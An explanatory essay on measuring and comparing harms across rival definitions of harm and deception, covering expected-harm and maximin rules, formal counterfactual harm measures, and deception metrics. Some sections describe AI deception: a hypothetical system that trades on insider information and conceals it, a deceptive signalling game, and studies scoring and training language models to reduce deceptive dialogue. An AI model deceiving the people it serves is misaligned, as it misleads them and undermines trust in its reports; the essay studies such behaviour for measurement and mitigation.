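# Comparing the size of harms under rival definitions of harm

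## Rival definitions of harm, and two rules for acting under them

Harm is, roughly, whatever makes a person's life go worse. Philosophers have offered several more precise definitions, which classify the same cases differently. A designer may want an AI system to avoid harm but have no settled view of which definition is right. The system could then score each available action under every plausible definition and either average the scores or use only the worst. Both methods require knowing how large a harm under one definition is compared with a harm under another.

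A *harm concept* is a definition of what counts as harm. A *harm measure* is a rule that uses a harm concept to assign a number to each action.

### What counts as harm

On the *counterfactual account*, an act harms people if they would have been better off without it. A thief who takes a commuter's bicycle harms her, because otherwise she would have ridden it to work. The account is simple and gets most everyday cases right. Johansson and Risberg describe a case it gets wrong in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. The Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, but would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman would have been worse off without the act, so the account implies that the Joker did not harm him, which is hard to believe.

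The *causal account* handles this better. It counts an act as harming people if the act causes them to be in a bad state, and a stinging eye is a bad state whatever else the Joker had planned. The difficulty is then what "bad state" means. If it means a state that is bad in itself, killing someone painlessly counts as harmless, since on a common view being dead is not bad in itself. If it means a state worse than the one before, a mother who drugs her recovering child so that some of his symptoms become chronic counts as not harming him, because he is no worse off than he was last week. Yet she has plainly harmed him. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends the "worse than before" reading. There are other readings too, so "the causal account" is a family of harm concepts.

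On the *non-comparative account*, to suffer harm is to be in a bad state, regardless of how things would have been or were before. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, sketches a version in which each component of a person's well-being has a threshold of acceptability, and a bad state is one below the threshold. This version implies that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers no harm, which Rabenberg thinks is a mistake. Rabenberg's second case suggests that the account also counts too much as harm. A magician replaces your torn-off arm with a mediocre one that hurts when you raise it. You are now in a bad state that the magician caused, but it would be odd to say that the magician harmed you. The non-comparative account overlaps with the causal one where "bad state" means bad in itself.

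Many philosophers also hold that *doing harm counts for more than allowing it*. The classic test is a pair of cases by James Rachels, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought what they did equally bad. Frances Kamm supports the distinction with a case in which a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto five others. If doing and allowing harm mattered equally, the bystander could turn the trolley or not, but it seems clear that the bystander must leave it alone.

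Strictly, this last view is about how much a harm matters, and one can add it to any of the definitions above. It belongs with them because it changes the numbers. A system that gives allowed harms half weight has a different harm measure from one that gives them full weight. (Warren Quinn's version of the view would not fit a multiplier so easily. Quinn holds that doing harm is harder to justify, and that an unjustified killing may still be no worse than an unjustified letting die.)

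Ben Bradley surveyed attempts to define harm in 2012 and concluded that the notion is "a Frankensteinian jumble". He advised replacing it with better-behaved notions, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) quotes his complaint at length. Johansson and Risberg reply that a run of failed definitions does not show the concept to be a patchwork. They propose that an event harms people if it adversely affects their well-being. This fits the awkward cases well, partly because it leaves "adversely affects" to the reader's judgement, and they grant that it is in some sense less informative than its rivals. This lack of detail matters more for machines than for people because, as Beckers and colleagues point out, an autonomous system has no informal understanding of harm to fall back on. Someone has to define harm for it, which revives the disagreements over how to do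 so.

### What counts as deception

Deception raises the same problem. A designer might want to rule out stating a falsehood, causing a false belief, or intending to cause one, but one can occur without the others even in ordinary examples, several of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She answers truthfully that he has been ill for a fortnight, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. Mary states no falsehood but intends John to believe one. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and unintentionally causes Paul to believe it is about C. S. Lewis. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators about where a comrade is by sending them to a cemetery, but he causes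 no false belief because the comrade happens to be hiding there.

The traditional definition of deception in philosophy requires both an intention to cause a false belief and the false belief itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes this definition for researchers who want to detect deception inside AI models, and adds that jokes, role play and mistakes can produce false statements that are not lies. Others find intention too hard to establish in a machine. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, sets intention aside and considers whether a system's signals lead people to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system.

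The choice between these definitions matters. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and a second to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of its runs, the system trades and does not admit it. Under a purely behavioural test, those runs can count as deceitful, even though the mechanism does not select the false report for its effect on anyone's beliefs.

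### Keeping several definitions at once

The argument against just picking one definition and accepting its bad cases is that nobody knows which to pick. Unruh argues in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* that neither comparative nor non-comparative accounts classify all harms correctly. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue more generally for doubt about contested moral questions, because equally thoughtful people disagree about them and people tend to be overconfident. They cite psychological research in which subjects who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time.

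The choice of definition can also greatly change the amount of harm measured. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a treatment for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The treatment cures 60% of those who take it and does nothing for the rest. Under a definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson, which compares each patient's outcome with the outcome without treatment, the treatment harms nobody. Under Beckers and colleagues' own definition, which adds a comparison with an alternative treatment that cures 80% and kills 20%, it harms 16% of patients.

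A designer who keeps several concepts can give each one a *credence*, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, with the credences adding up to 1. A credence can also represent the share of a population that endorses an ethical theory, which is mostly how Szabo and Modgil (2026) use it in *Accounting for Context*. If a population is split evenly between two theories, each gets a credence of 0.5. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations.

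Unruh instead combines two accounts into one, which counts both loss of well-being and the presence of ill-being as harms. A designer who accepts this does not need to hedge between the two accounts, but still has to decide how much loss of well-being counts the same as a given amount of ill-being before adding them up.

Developers' actual instructions to AI models are looser than these definitions and rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its AI model Claude to behave, lists several factors that affect how much weight a harm deserves, including the action's counterfactual impact and whether Claude is the proximate cause. It treats direct harms as generally worse than harms Claude facilitates, and has separate entries for being truthful and being non-deceptive. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh these considerations by judgement, and does not present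 them as rival definitions or assign credences to them.

Doubt about definitions is different from doubt about facts, and a drone example from Beckers and colleagues contains both. A military drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone cannot tell which camp is which, a factual uncertainty that better cameras would reduce. It bombs a camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. Better cameras would not settle whether the drone harmed the refugees, because that depends on the definition of harm. On the counterfactual account it did not, because the rebels would have killed them anyway, but on a causal account that counts death as a bad state, it did.

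### Two rules

Suppose a designer has a list of *n* harm concepts. *H*ᵢ(*a*) is the harm of action *a* under concept *i*, where zero means no harm, and *c*ᵢ is the credence in that concept.

The *expected harm* of an action is its average harm across the concepts, weighted by credence:

EH(*a*) = *c*₁*H*₁(*a*) + *c*₂*H*₂(*a*) + … + *c*ₙ*H*ₙ(*a*)

The system picks the action with the lowest total.

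*Maximin* judges each action by its worst score and picks the action whose worst score is least bad. The name comes from decision theory, where scores measure something good and the rule maximizes the minimum. Harm is bad, so here the rule makes the largest harm as small as possible:

choose the *a* that minimizes max{*H*₁(*a*), …, *H*ₙ(*a*)}

This formula does not use credences, so any concept on the list counts in full, however unlikely. A designer who uses maximin therefore has to be careful about what goes on the list. Both rules are standard tools for uncertainty about outcomes. Beckers and colleagues note in *Quantifying Harm* that they apply to harm as well as to utility, but using them across definitions of harm is a further step.

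The definitions can give different results, as in this made-up case. A patient must take one of two drugs to stop her infecting other people. Without either, she will have a painful rash. Drug A clears the rash but reduces her exceptional memory to an ordinary one. Drug B doesn't affect her memory but makes the rash slightly worse. One team scores counterfactual harm in quality-of-life points. Another scores non-comparative harm on a scale of how severe a bad state is, and gives drug A zero because an ordinary memory is not a bad state.

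| | Counterfactual harm (credence 0.4) | Non-comparative harm (credence 0.6) | Expected harm | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Drug B | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 3 |

Averaging favours drug A, and maximin favours drug B. But both results treat a point from the first team as equal to a point from the second, and nothing so far supports that.

### Three units of one harm against three of another

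What we can infer from a number depends on the kind of scale it belongs to. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. If someone ranks three days as cool, warm and hot, we can't tell whether the step from warm to hot is bigger than the step from cool to warm, and any numbers that rise in the same order represent the ranking equally well.

An *interval scale* also fixes the relative size of differences. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example. The rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios of the readings mean nothing, so 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10. Replacing every score *x* with *kx* + *m*, for any positive *k* and any *m*, loses no information.

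A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, and can be rescaled only by multiplying by a positive *k*. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so two metres is twice one metre, and the ratio is the same in feet.

A harm measure can plausibly be a ratio scale, with zero for no harm, but the size of its unit is still a free choice. Changing the unit can change which drug a rule selects, even though the facts about the patient and both definitions stay the same. If the second team halves its unit, drug B's severity score rises from 3 to 6, and maximin switches to drug A. If the team instead makes its unit three times as large as the original, drug B's severity score falls to 1, its expected harm falls to 1.0, and averaging switches to drug B.

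Three units of harm on one definition may be more or less than three units on another, or there may be no fact about which is greater. The *exchange rate* between feet and metres (how many units of one measure equal one unit of the other) is easy to find because both measure length, so one can hold the two rulers side by side. Counterfactual harm and non-comparative harm are different things, and it is not obvious how to compare their units. Normalization, which rescales the measures until they share a property such as their range, would produce a rate, but someone has to defend the choice of property. Averaging and maximin also need somewhat different comparisons.

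Beckers and colleagues observe that summing harm over a population assumes that a harm of 1 to one person should be treated the same as a harm of 1 to another.

The problem comes from the philosophical debate over moral uncertainty, which is about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Catholic theologians argued over similar questions from the sixteenth century. Ted Lockhart wrote the first modern book on the subject in 2000, Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli took up the comparison problem over the following decade, and William MacAskill developed it further in a doctoral thesis and then in *Moral Uncertainty*. That book uses the term *choiceworthiness* for the strength of the reasons for an action according to a given theory, and its default rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Minimizing expected harm is the same rule with harm as the only consideration. Choiceworthiness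 sometimes can't be compared across theories, which MacAskill and colleagues count among the most serious problems for their approach. Szabo and Modgil, who apply the framework to AI, mention that an absolute prohibition on torture may give it a negative score ten times as large as a consequentialist theory would, but they set aside how to assign the exact values.

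## How a definition of harm becomes a number

The counterfactual account counts the theft of the commuter's bicycle as a harm, but does not give the harm a size. To calculate a size, a system also needs a *baseline*, the situation against which it measures her loss; a test of causation, which determines whether the thief caused the loss; and a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for her. Two designers who accept the counterfactual account can make these choices differently and therefore get different scores for the same theft.

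The utility function determines the unit of harm. If it counts dollars, harm is measured in dollars, and if it assigns 1 to survival and 0 to death, harm is measured in deaths. The designer also has to decide whose preferences the function represents. Beckers and colleagues point out that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might use the parent's utility function instead of the child's. The baseline and the test of causation are harder to settle, and two formal measures of harm from the machine learning literature differ on both.

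### Harm against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed one of them in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a chosen *default action*, such as giving a placebo. If the agent took action *a* and outcome *y* followed, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*′ | *a*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *y*)}

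Here *ā* is the default action, *y*′ is an outcome it might have had, and P(*y*′ | *a*, *y*) is the probability that it would have had that outcome, given what actually happened. The sum runs over all such outcomes, and *U* is the person's utility. Taking the maximum with zero leaves out the cases where the default would have been worse for the person. Those count as benefit, which has a mirror-image formula. To score an action before taking it, the agent averages *h* over the action's possible outcomes.

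An action's average utility, minus that of the default, equals its average benefit minus its average harm. An agent that only maximizes utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for slightly more extra benefit. Richens and colleagues want agents that are more reluctant than this, so they have them maximize

*U* − λ*h*

where λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. At λ = 0 the agent is indifferent to harm as such. At λ = 1 it needs two units of benefit to make up for each unit of harm.

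They tried this on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A dose low enough to cut harm by 90% reduces the drug's effect by only 2%.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution, as their example of an investment assistant shows. Alice has put $80 into the stock market. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade. It shrinks or cancels the investment because it treats every possible market loss as if it had caused it. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone makes the trade or, if it is only slightly harm-averse, raises the stake.

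Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no objective that depends only on actions and outcomes is safe in every environment. For any such objective, some change in how outcomes come about will lead the agent to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if its designers retrain it.

### Harm against a default utility

Beckers and colleagues, in the expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm*, use a *default utility* instead, a level of well-being *d* below which harm begins. Suppose that action *a* led to outcome *o*, and that taking *a* rather than some alternative *a*′ caused *o* rather than a different outcome *o*′. The harm relative to that alternative is

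max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*))

where *u* is the person's utility. The harm of *a* is the largest such figure over all the alternatives, or zero if *a* did not cause the outcome.

Because of the minimum in the formula, merely missing a windfall does not count as harm. Suppose a waiter's utility is his tip in dollars divided by 100. The bill is $100 and a 20% tip is customary, so *d* is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and leaves all of it, she does no harm, because she had no better alternative. If she leaves only $1 of the $5, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more is harmless, although $30 would be best for the waiter.

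The recommendation can depend on *d*. In another of their examples, a doctor can prescribe a drug that keeps a patient stable, at utility 0.5, or operate. Surgery restores full health, at utility 1, but carries a small risk of death, at utility 0. Suppose the risk is 1%. If the patient regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, *d* is 1. The drug then does about 0.5 units of harm and surgery does 0.01, so the doctor should operate. If the patient has got used to life on the drug, *d* is 0.5. The drug then does no harm and surgery does 0.005 units, so the doctor should prescribe the drug.

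### What the action caused

Richens and colleagues use the *but-for* test, which says that an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same outcome, as with the drone that bombs refugees whom rebels were about to kill. For cases like this, they let the user ignore some of the action's effects, such as its effect on what the rebels do, and compute only the *direct* harm.

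The choice between direct and total harm is then a matter of judgement. In one case from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve, a better thief, from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead from a distance because Eve is about to torture him to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, and in both the direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the theft.

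Beckers and colleagues build their remedy into their definition of causation, which allows one to change the action while holding other facts as they actually were. The rebels did not attack, and if that fact is held fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing caused their deaths.

*Counterfactual harm* gives a counterexample to this. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. But the second sniper did not in fact fire. We may hold that fact fixed when we imagine the rescue attempt, and then the rescue succeeds. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

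### One disease, two treatments

Both teams apply their measures to the disease mentioned earlier, which kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 20% of patients dead, so a system that only counted deaths could not choose between them. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

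Calculating harm requires knowing which patients would die under each option. *Counterfactual harm* uses a model in which 50% of patients would recover unaided, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. These three traits are independent. Survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, so harm is a share of patients.

For Richens and colleagues, the default action is to leave patients untreated. Patients die under Treatment 1 only if they are resistant to it and would also have died untreated, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it. Half of them would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

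Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at 1, the utility of a cured patient, and compare every option with every other. Under Treatment 1, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of patients again die. Of these, the 80% without the allergy would have survived under Treatment 2, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The rest would have died under any option, so Treatment 1 did not cause their deaths.

Treatment 2 scores 0.20, the full share of patients it kills. That includes some patients (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4% of all patients) who would have died under any option. Beckers and colleagues count them because the treatment killed them before the disease could. A but-for test would exclude them, and Treatment 2 would score 0.16, the same as Treatment 1. So on this measure, the two treatments score differently only because of the test of causation.

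Beckers and colleagues do not publish a figure for the harm of leaving patients untreated, but one can calculate it in the same way. Half of untreated patients die. At least one of the treatments would have saved all of them except those who are both resistant and allergic, a share of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The harm of no treatment is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.46, whereas it is 0 on the measure of Richens and colleagues.

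Richens and colleagues allow other default actions too. The table adds the results for two of them, worked out from the same model.

| | Deaths | Harm if default is no treatment | Harm if default is Treatment 1 | Harm if default is Treatment 2 | Harm against a default utility of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
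| Treatment 2 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 |

Any default action does zero harm compared with itself, so Treatment 2 looks worse than Treatment 1 against two of the default actions and better against the third. Halving the default utility to 0.5 would also halve every figure in the last column. A designer who averages the two measures has to assume that they share a unit. If the designer uses maximin instead, moving a baseline may change the choice.

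### Is it harmless to treat nobody?

Beckers and colleagues call the no-treatment default "highly problematic". Under this default, treating nobody causes zero harm even though half the patients die, so an agent that minimized harm would do nothing rather than give Treatment 2.

In the appendices to *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues answer an earlier version of this complaint. They write that they claimed only that no action is harmful compared with itself, not that the default action is harmless. The user chooses the default to fit the question. If a doctor neglects to give Treatment 1 when clinical guidelines require it, the right comparison is with Treatment 1, and the harm is above zero (0.30 in the table). If a passing stranger with no duty of care does nothing, the right comparison is with no treatment, and the stranger has failed to benefit the patient without harming anyone.

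The objection also assumes that the agent considers only harm, whereas Richens and colleagues have it maximize *U* − λ*h*. Under that objective, giving no treatment scores 0.5 and giving Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers to do nothing only if λ is above 3. A λ of 3 is quite harm-averse, though well below the 100 in the aripiprazole example.

They in turn object to the 0.16 for Treatment 1. No patient does worse on Treatment 1 than with no treatment. They argue that if some patients would have done better on Treatment 2, people normally call Treatment 1 less beneficial for those patients, not harmful. Medicine usually measures a drug's harms against a placebo, and a measure that always compares a treatment with the best alternative cannot do this. They also object that checking every alternative, and every set of facts one might hold fixed, is impractical for large problems.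 Beckers and colleagues accept that the worst case is intractable but expect most real cases to involve few enough variables to be tractable.

The reply about defaults seems right, but it leaves the designer with a lot to do. Richens and colleagues say they have no general method for choosing a default action. Beckers and colleagues have none for choosing a default utility, and they regard this as a strength. In their example, an automated system that usually beats human doctors at reading brain scans misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family thinks the hospital harmed him, because a human would probably have spotted the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy. Beckers and colleagues model this as a disagreement about the default, as they do disagreement over euthanasia. This clarifies what people disagree about, but someone still has to choose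 a default before an AI system can produce a number.

### Who gets treated

The same issue has caused a dispute in precision medicine, the attempt to fit treatments to individual patients. Beckers and colleagues describe the positions. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule, which is to treat if the average treatment effect is positive, meaning that more patients recover with treatment than without. Mueller and Pearl want doctors to consider two further quantities. Pr(B), the probability of benefit, is the share of patients who would recover if treated and die if not. Pr(H), the probability of harm, is the share who would die if treated and recover if not. Mueller and Pearl interpret "first do no harm" as a reason to give Pr(H) more weight. They do not state an exact rule, but Dawid and Senn take them to be suggesting something like this:

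treat if Pr(B) > (1 + λ) Pr(H)

The average treatment effect equals Pr(B) − Pr(H), so setting λ to 0 gives the standard rule. Sarvet and Stensrud side with Dawid and Senn, and extend the standard rule to cases with more treatments and outcomes. In those cases, the rule is to maximize average utility.

Suppose that Treatment 2 is the only one available. It saves 40% of patients (0.5 × 0.8) and kills another 10%, who would have recovered without it. Dawid and Senn would treat, since survival rises from 50% to 80%. A doctor who followed the other rule with λ above 3 would not treat, so 30 more patients in every 100 would die. For Treatment 1, Pr(H) is zero, so the two rules agree.

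Pr(H) is also hard to estimate. No trial can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so a trial can show only that 50% survive untreated and 80% survive treated. Treatments 1 and 2 would both produce those results. If all the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have died anyway, its Pr(H) is 0, and if all of them would have recovered unaided, it is 0.2. The 0.10 figure assumes that the allergy is independent of the ability to recover unaided. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their measure requires a causal model and cannot be calculated from outcome data alone.

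Mueller and Pearl's definition of harm compares treatment with no treatment, so Beckers and colleagues think their objections to Richens and colleagues also apply to this definition.

### How much deception?

Deception also needs a number if a system is to weigh it against other harms, but some formal definitions do not supply one. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli published one such definition in 2023, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate and test it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). Under this definition, an agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S does not believe it.

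The definition refers only to behaviour, so it can apply to machines. T believes a claim if T acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim is false. Roughly, S intends an effect if S would have been willing to act differently had the effect been guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it either defends or retreats. A target sees this move but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. Attacking benefits the target only if the signaller is weak. The signaller mainly wants to avoid an attack, so its best policy is always to defend, and the target's best policy is to attack only if the signaller retreats. When a weak signaller defends, all three conditions hold and it deceives the target.

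Their algorithm checks a policy in every possible situation and labels it deceptive as soon as one situation meets the conditions. Bluffing one time in ten gets the same label as bluffing every time. That suits their purpose of blocking deceptive policies during training, but it does not help a system decide whether a small deception is worse than a small injury.

The size of a deception could be how far it moves the victim's beliefs from the truth, or how much utility the victim loses. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses the loss of utility, comparing the victim's choice with that of a more sophisticated agent who can see through the deception.

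The loss of utility and the effect on belief can differ greatly, even in the war game. When a weak signaller bluffs, the target misses an attack worth 1 unit of utility, which is all it had at stake. But the target was 90% confident that the signaller was strong before the signal, and it remains 90% confident afterwards because strong and weak signallers both defend. The size of the effect on belief depends on the baseline, as the size of a harm does. It is 0 relative to the target's belief before the signal and 0.9 relative to the belief an honest signal would have produced.

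### Five scores for the same conversations

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares five deception metrics on the same simulated conversations. In each conversation, one language model tried to persuade or bargain with another, acting as a seller promoting a house, a nutritionist giving advice, a charity worker asking for a donation, or a player dividing up books, hats and balls. Other language models scored the results, partly by estimating what the listener believed at each point. The table gives each metric's average score, which Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and its correlation with human ratings.

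| Metric | What it measures | House | Nutrition | Charity | Bargaining | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of utterances judged deceptive | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Deception rating | How deceptive each utterance is, from 1 to 5 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | Share of utterances giving false information | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
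| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

Which task involves the most deception depends on the metric. Charity appeals are the most deceptive by belief misalignment and the least deceptive by deception rating and falsehood count. Bargaining ranks first or ties for first on three metrics but ranks last on belief misalignment. Scores also vary a lot between conversations on the same task, with standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.27.

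Two conversations show why. In one, a charity worker says nothing false but steers the donor away from the charity's weak points. The deception count is 0, while belief misalignment, before rescaling, is 0.25, which is high for that task. In the other, a seller answers every question about a house truthfully, and the buyer corrects several wrong initial beliefs. Deceptive regret is therefore 2 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 2.5. (Despite its name, this metric does not measure lost utility.) Belief misalignment is −0.67 because the buyer ends up with accurate beliefs.

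Abdulhai and colleagues prefer belief misalignment because it agrees best with human ratings. But those ratings came from 20 annotators and covered 60 conversations, and in a sample that small, the gap between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance. The metric also depends on a language model's estimates of what the listener believes. In their nutrition example, it detects a patient's false belief about carbohydrates, which they attribute to a hedged remark by the nutritionist. But the patient's estimated belief had already changed after the nutritionist's first reply, which was about protein.

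They also trained a model to lower its belief misalignment when selling houses. It scored 0.11, against 0.49 for a standard model, which they report as a 77.6% reduction in deception. Before rescaling, scores on this task generally ran from −1 to 0.5, with 0 for a conversation that leaves the buyer's beliefs as accurate as before. If the rescaling was linear over that range, such a conversation would score about 0.67. Both models would then leave buyers better informed on average, and the percentage would be meaningless because it is measured from 0 rather than from the neutral score of about 0.67.

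## What averaging and worst-case rules each need to compare

As the two-drug example showed, changing the unit of one harm measure can change the choice under both averaging and maximin. Moving the zero of one measure can change the choice under maximin, but it never changes which action has the lowest expected harm.

### A bad test result

Suppose an AI assistant handles messages for a clinic. On a Friday evening it receives a bad test result, and the patient cannot see a doctor before Monday. The assistant can withhold the result until then, tell her in stages over the weekend, or tell her everything at once. Its designers are unsure whether harm is lost wellbeing (W) or being misled (D), and give each concept a credence of 0.5. These are their invented scores:

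| Action | W | D |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 5 |
| Tell in stages | 3 | 3 |
| Tell at once | 10 | 0 |

Let one unit of D be worth *w* units of W. In units of W, the two rules then give these totals:

| Action | Expected harm | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 2.5*w* | 5*w* |
| Tell in stages | 1.5 + 1.5*w* | 3 or 3*w*, whichever is larger |
| Tell at once | 5 | 10 |

Expected harm is lowest for withholding if *w* is below 1.5, for telling in stages if *w* is between 1.5 and 2.33, and for telling at once if *w* is higher. Under maximin, the same two switches occur at 0.6 and 3.33. At *w* = 1, therefore, averaging favours withholding while maximin favours telling in stages.

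Averaging multiplies each D score by both the exchange rate *w* and the credence in D, so raising *w* from 1 to 2 has the same effect on the choice as raising the credence from one half to two thirds. Designers who argue carefully over credences but accept whatever units the two teams happened to use have therefore deliberately chosen only one of the two factors that determine D's weight.

### Which rescalings leave the choice unchanged

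The economist Amartya Sen developed a general way to find out what a rule needs to compare while working on how to rank policies that help some people and hurt others. Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no ranking rule can meet a few reasonable conditions if it uses only each person's own ordering of the policies. In 1970, Sen argued that such a rule has too little information. He let rules use a numerical utility for each person, and then specified which features of the numbers carry information.

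Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that if two sets of numbers represent the same facts, a rule must give the same ranking for both. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, count a comparison as meaningful only if it comes out the same way in every set of numbers that represents the same facts. One can therefore test what information a rule needs by rescaling the numbers in various ways and seeing which rescalings leave its ranking unchanged. The rule does not need the information that those rescalings destroy.

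The method works equally well with harm concepts in place of people. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin (1979) similarly replaced people with possible states of the world. MacAskill and colleagues use the analogy for moral theories.

Expected harm depends only on differences. For two actions *a* and *b*,

EH(*a*) − EH(*b*) = *c*₁[*H*₁(*a*) − *H*₁(*b*)] + … + *c*ₙ[*H*ₙ(*a*) − *H*ₙ(*b*)]

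Suppose the designers multiply every measure by the same positive number *r* and add a separate number *m*ᵢ to each. Each *m*ᵢ cancels inside its bracket and every bracket is multiplied by *r*, so the whole difference keeps its sign and the ranking stays the same. If *r* varies from one measure to another, the relative weights of the brackets change, and the ranking can change too. Averaging therefore needs *unit comparability*, meaning that it makes sense to say that a difference on one harm measure is larger than a difference on another. The measures do not need to share a zero.

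Strictly, averaging needs a little more than the order of the differences, as Baccelli notes in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2022). If three concepts are equally credible, and an action is 5 units better than its alternative on one and 3 units worse on each of the others, the action loses by 1 unit. If the 5 were a 7, it would win by 1, although the order of the three differences would be the same. Averaging therefore requires the relative sizes of the differences, which a common unit provides.

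Maximin depends only on how the scores rank against one another, within and across measures. Applying the same increasing function to every score on every measure doesn't change which score is an action's worst, or which action has the least bad worst score. Squaring is one such function, as long as no score is negative. With *w* = 1, squaring turns the worst scores of 5, 3 and 10 into 25, 9 and 100, and maximin still selects telling the patient in stages. Under averaging, the choice moves from withholding to telling in stages, because the expected harms go from 2.5, 3 and 5 to 12.5, 9 and 50.

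Maximin can work with ordinal scores, but only if a "3" on one measure is as bad as a "3" on the other. This condition is called *level comparability*, and it means we can meaningfully say that an action scores higher on one harm measure than on another.

### Moving one zero

Level comparability requires the measures' zero points to match, and changing a baseline can shift one of them. Suppose the D team measures deception against a baseline of telling the patient everything in her file. All three actions leave out some minor findings, so each D score rises by 8. If the baseline is instead the amount of misunderstanding patients usually have after an appointment, each D score falls by 3, and telling at once scores −3, a benefit. Let *k* be the amount added to every D score, with *w* kept at 1.

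| *k* | Worst scores (withhold, stages, at once) | Maximin | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2, 3, 10 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0 | 5, 3, 10 | Tell in stages | Withhold |
| 8 | 13, 11, 10 | Tell at once | Withhold |

The recommended action changes at *k* = −2 and *k* = 7 under maximin, but never changes under expected harm. The differences between the actions are the same in all three rows.

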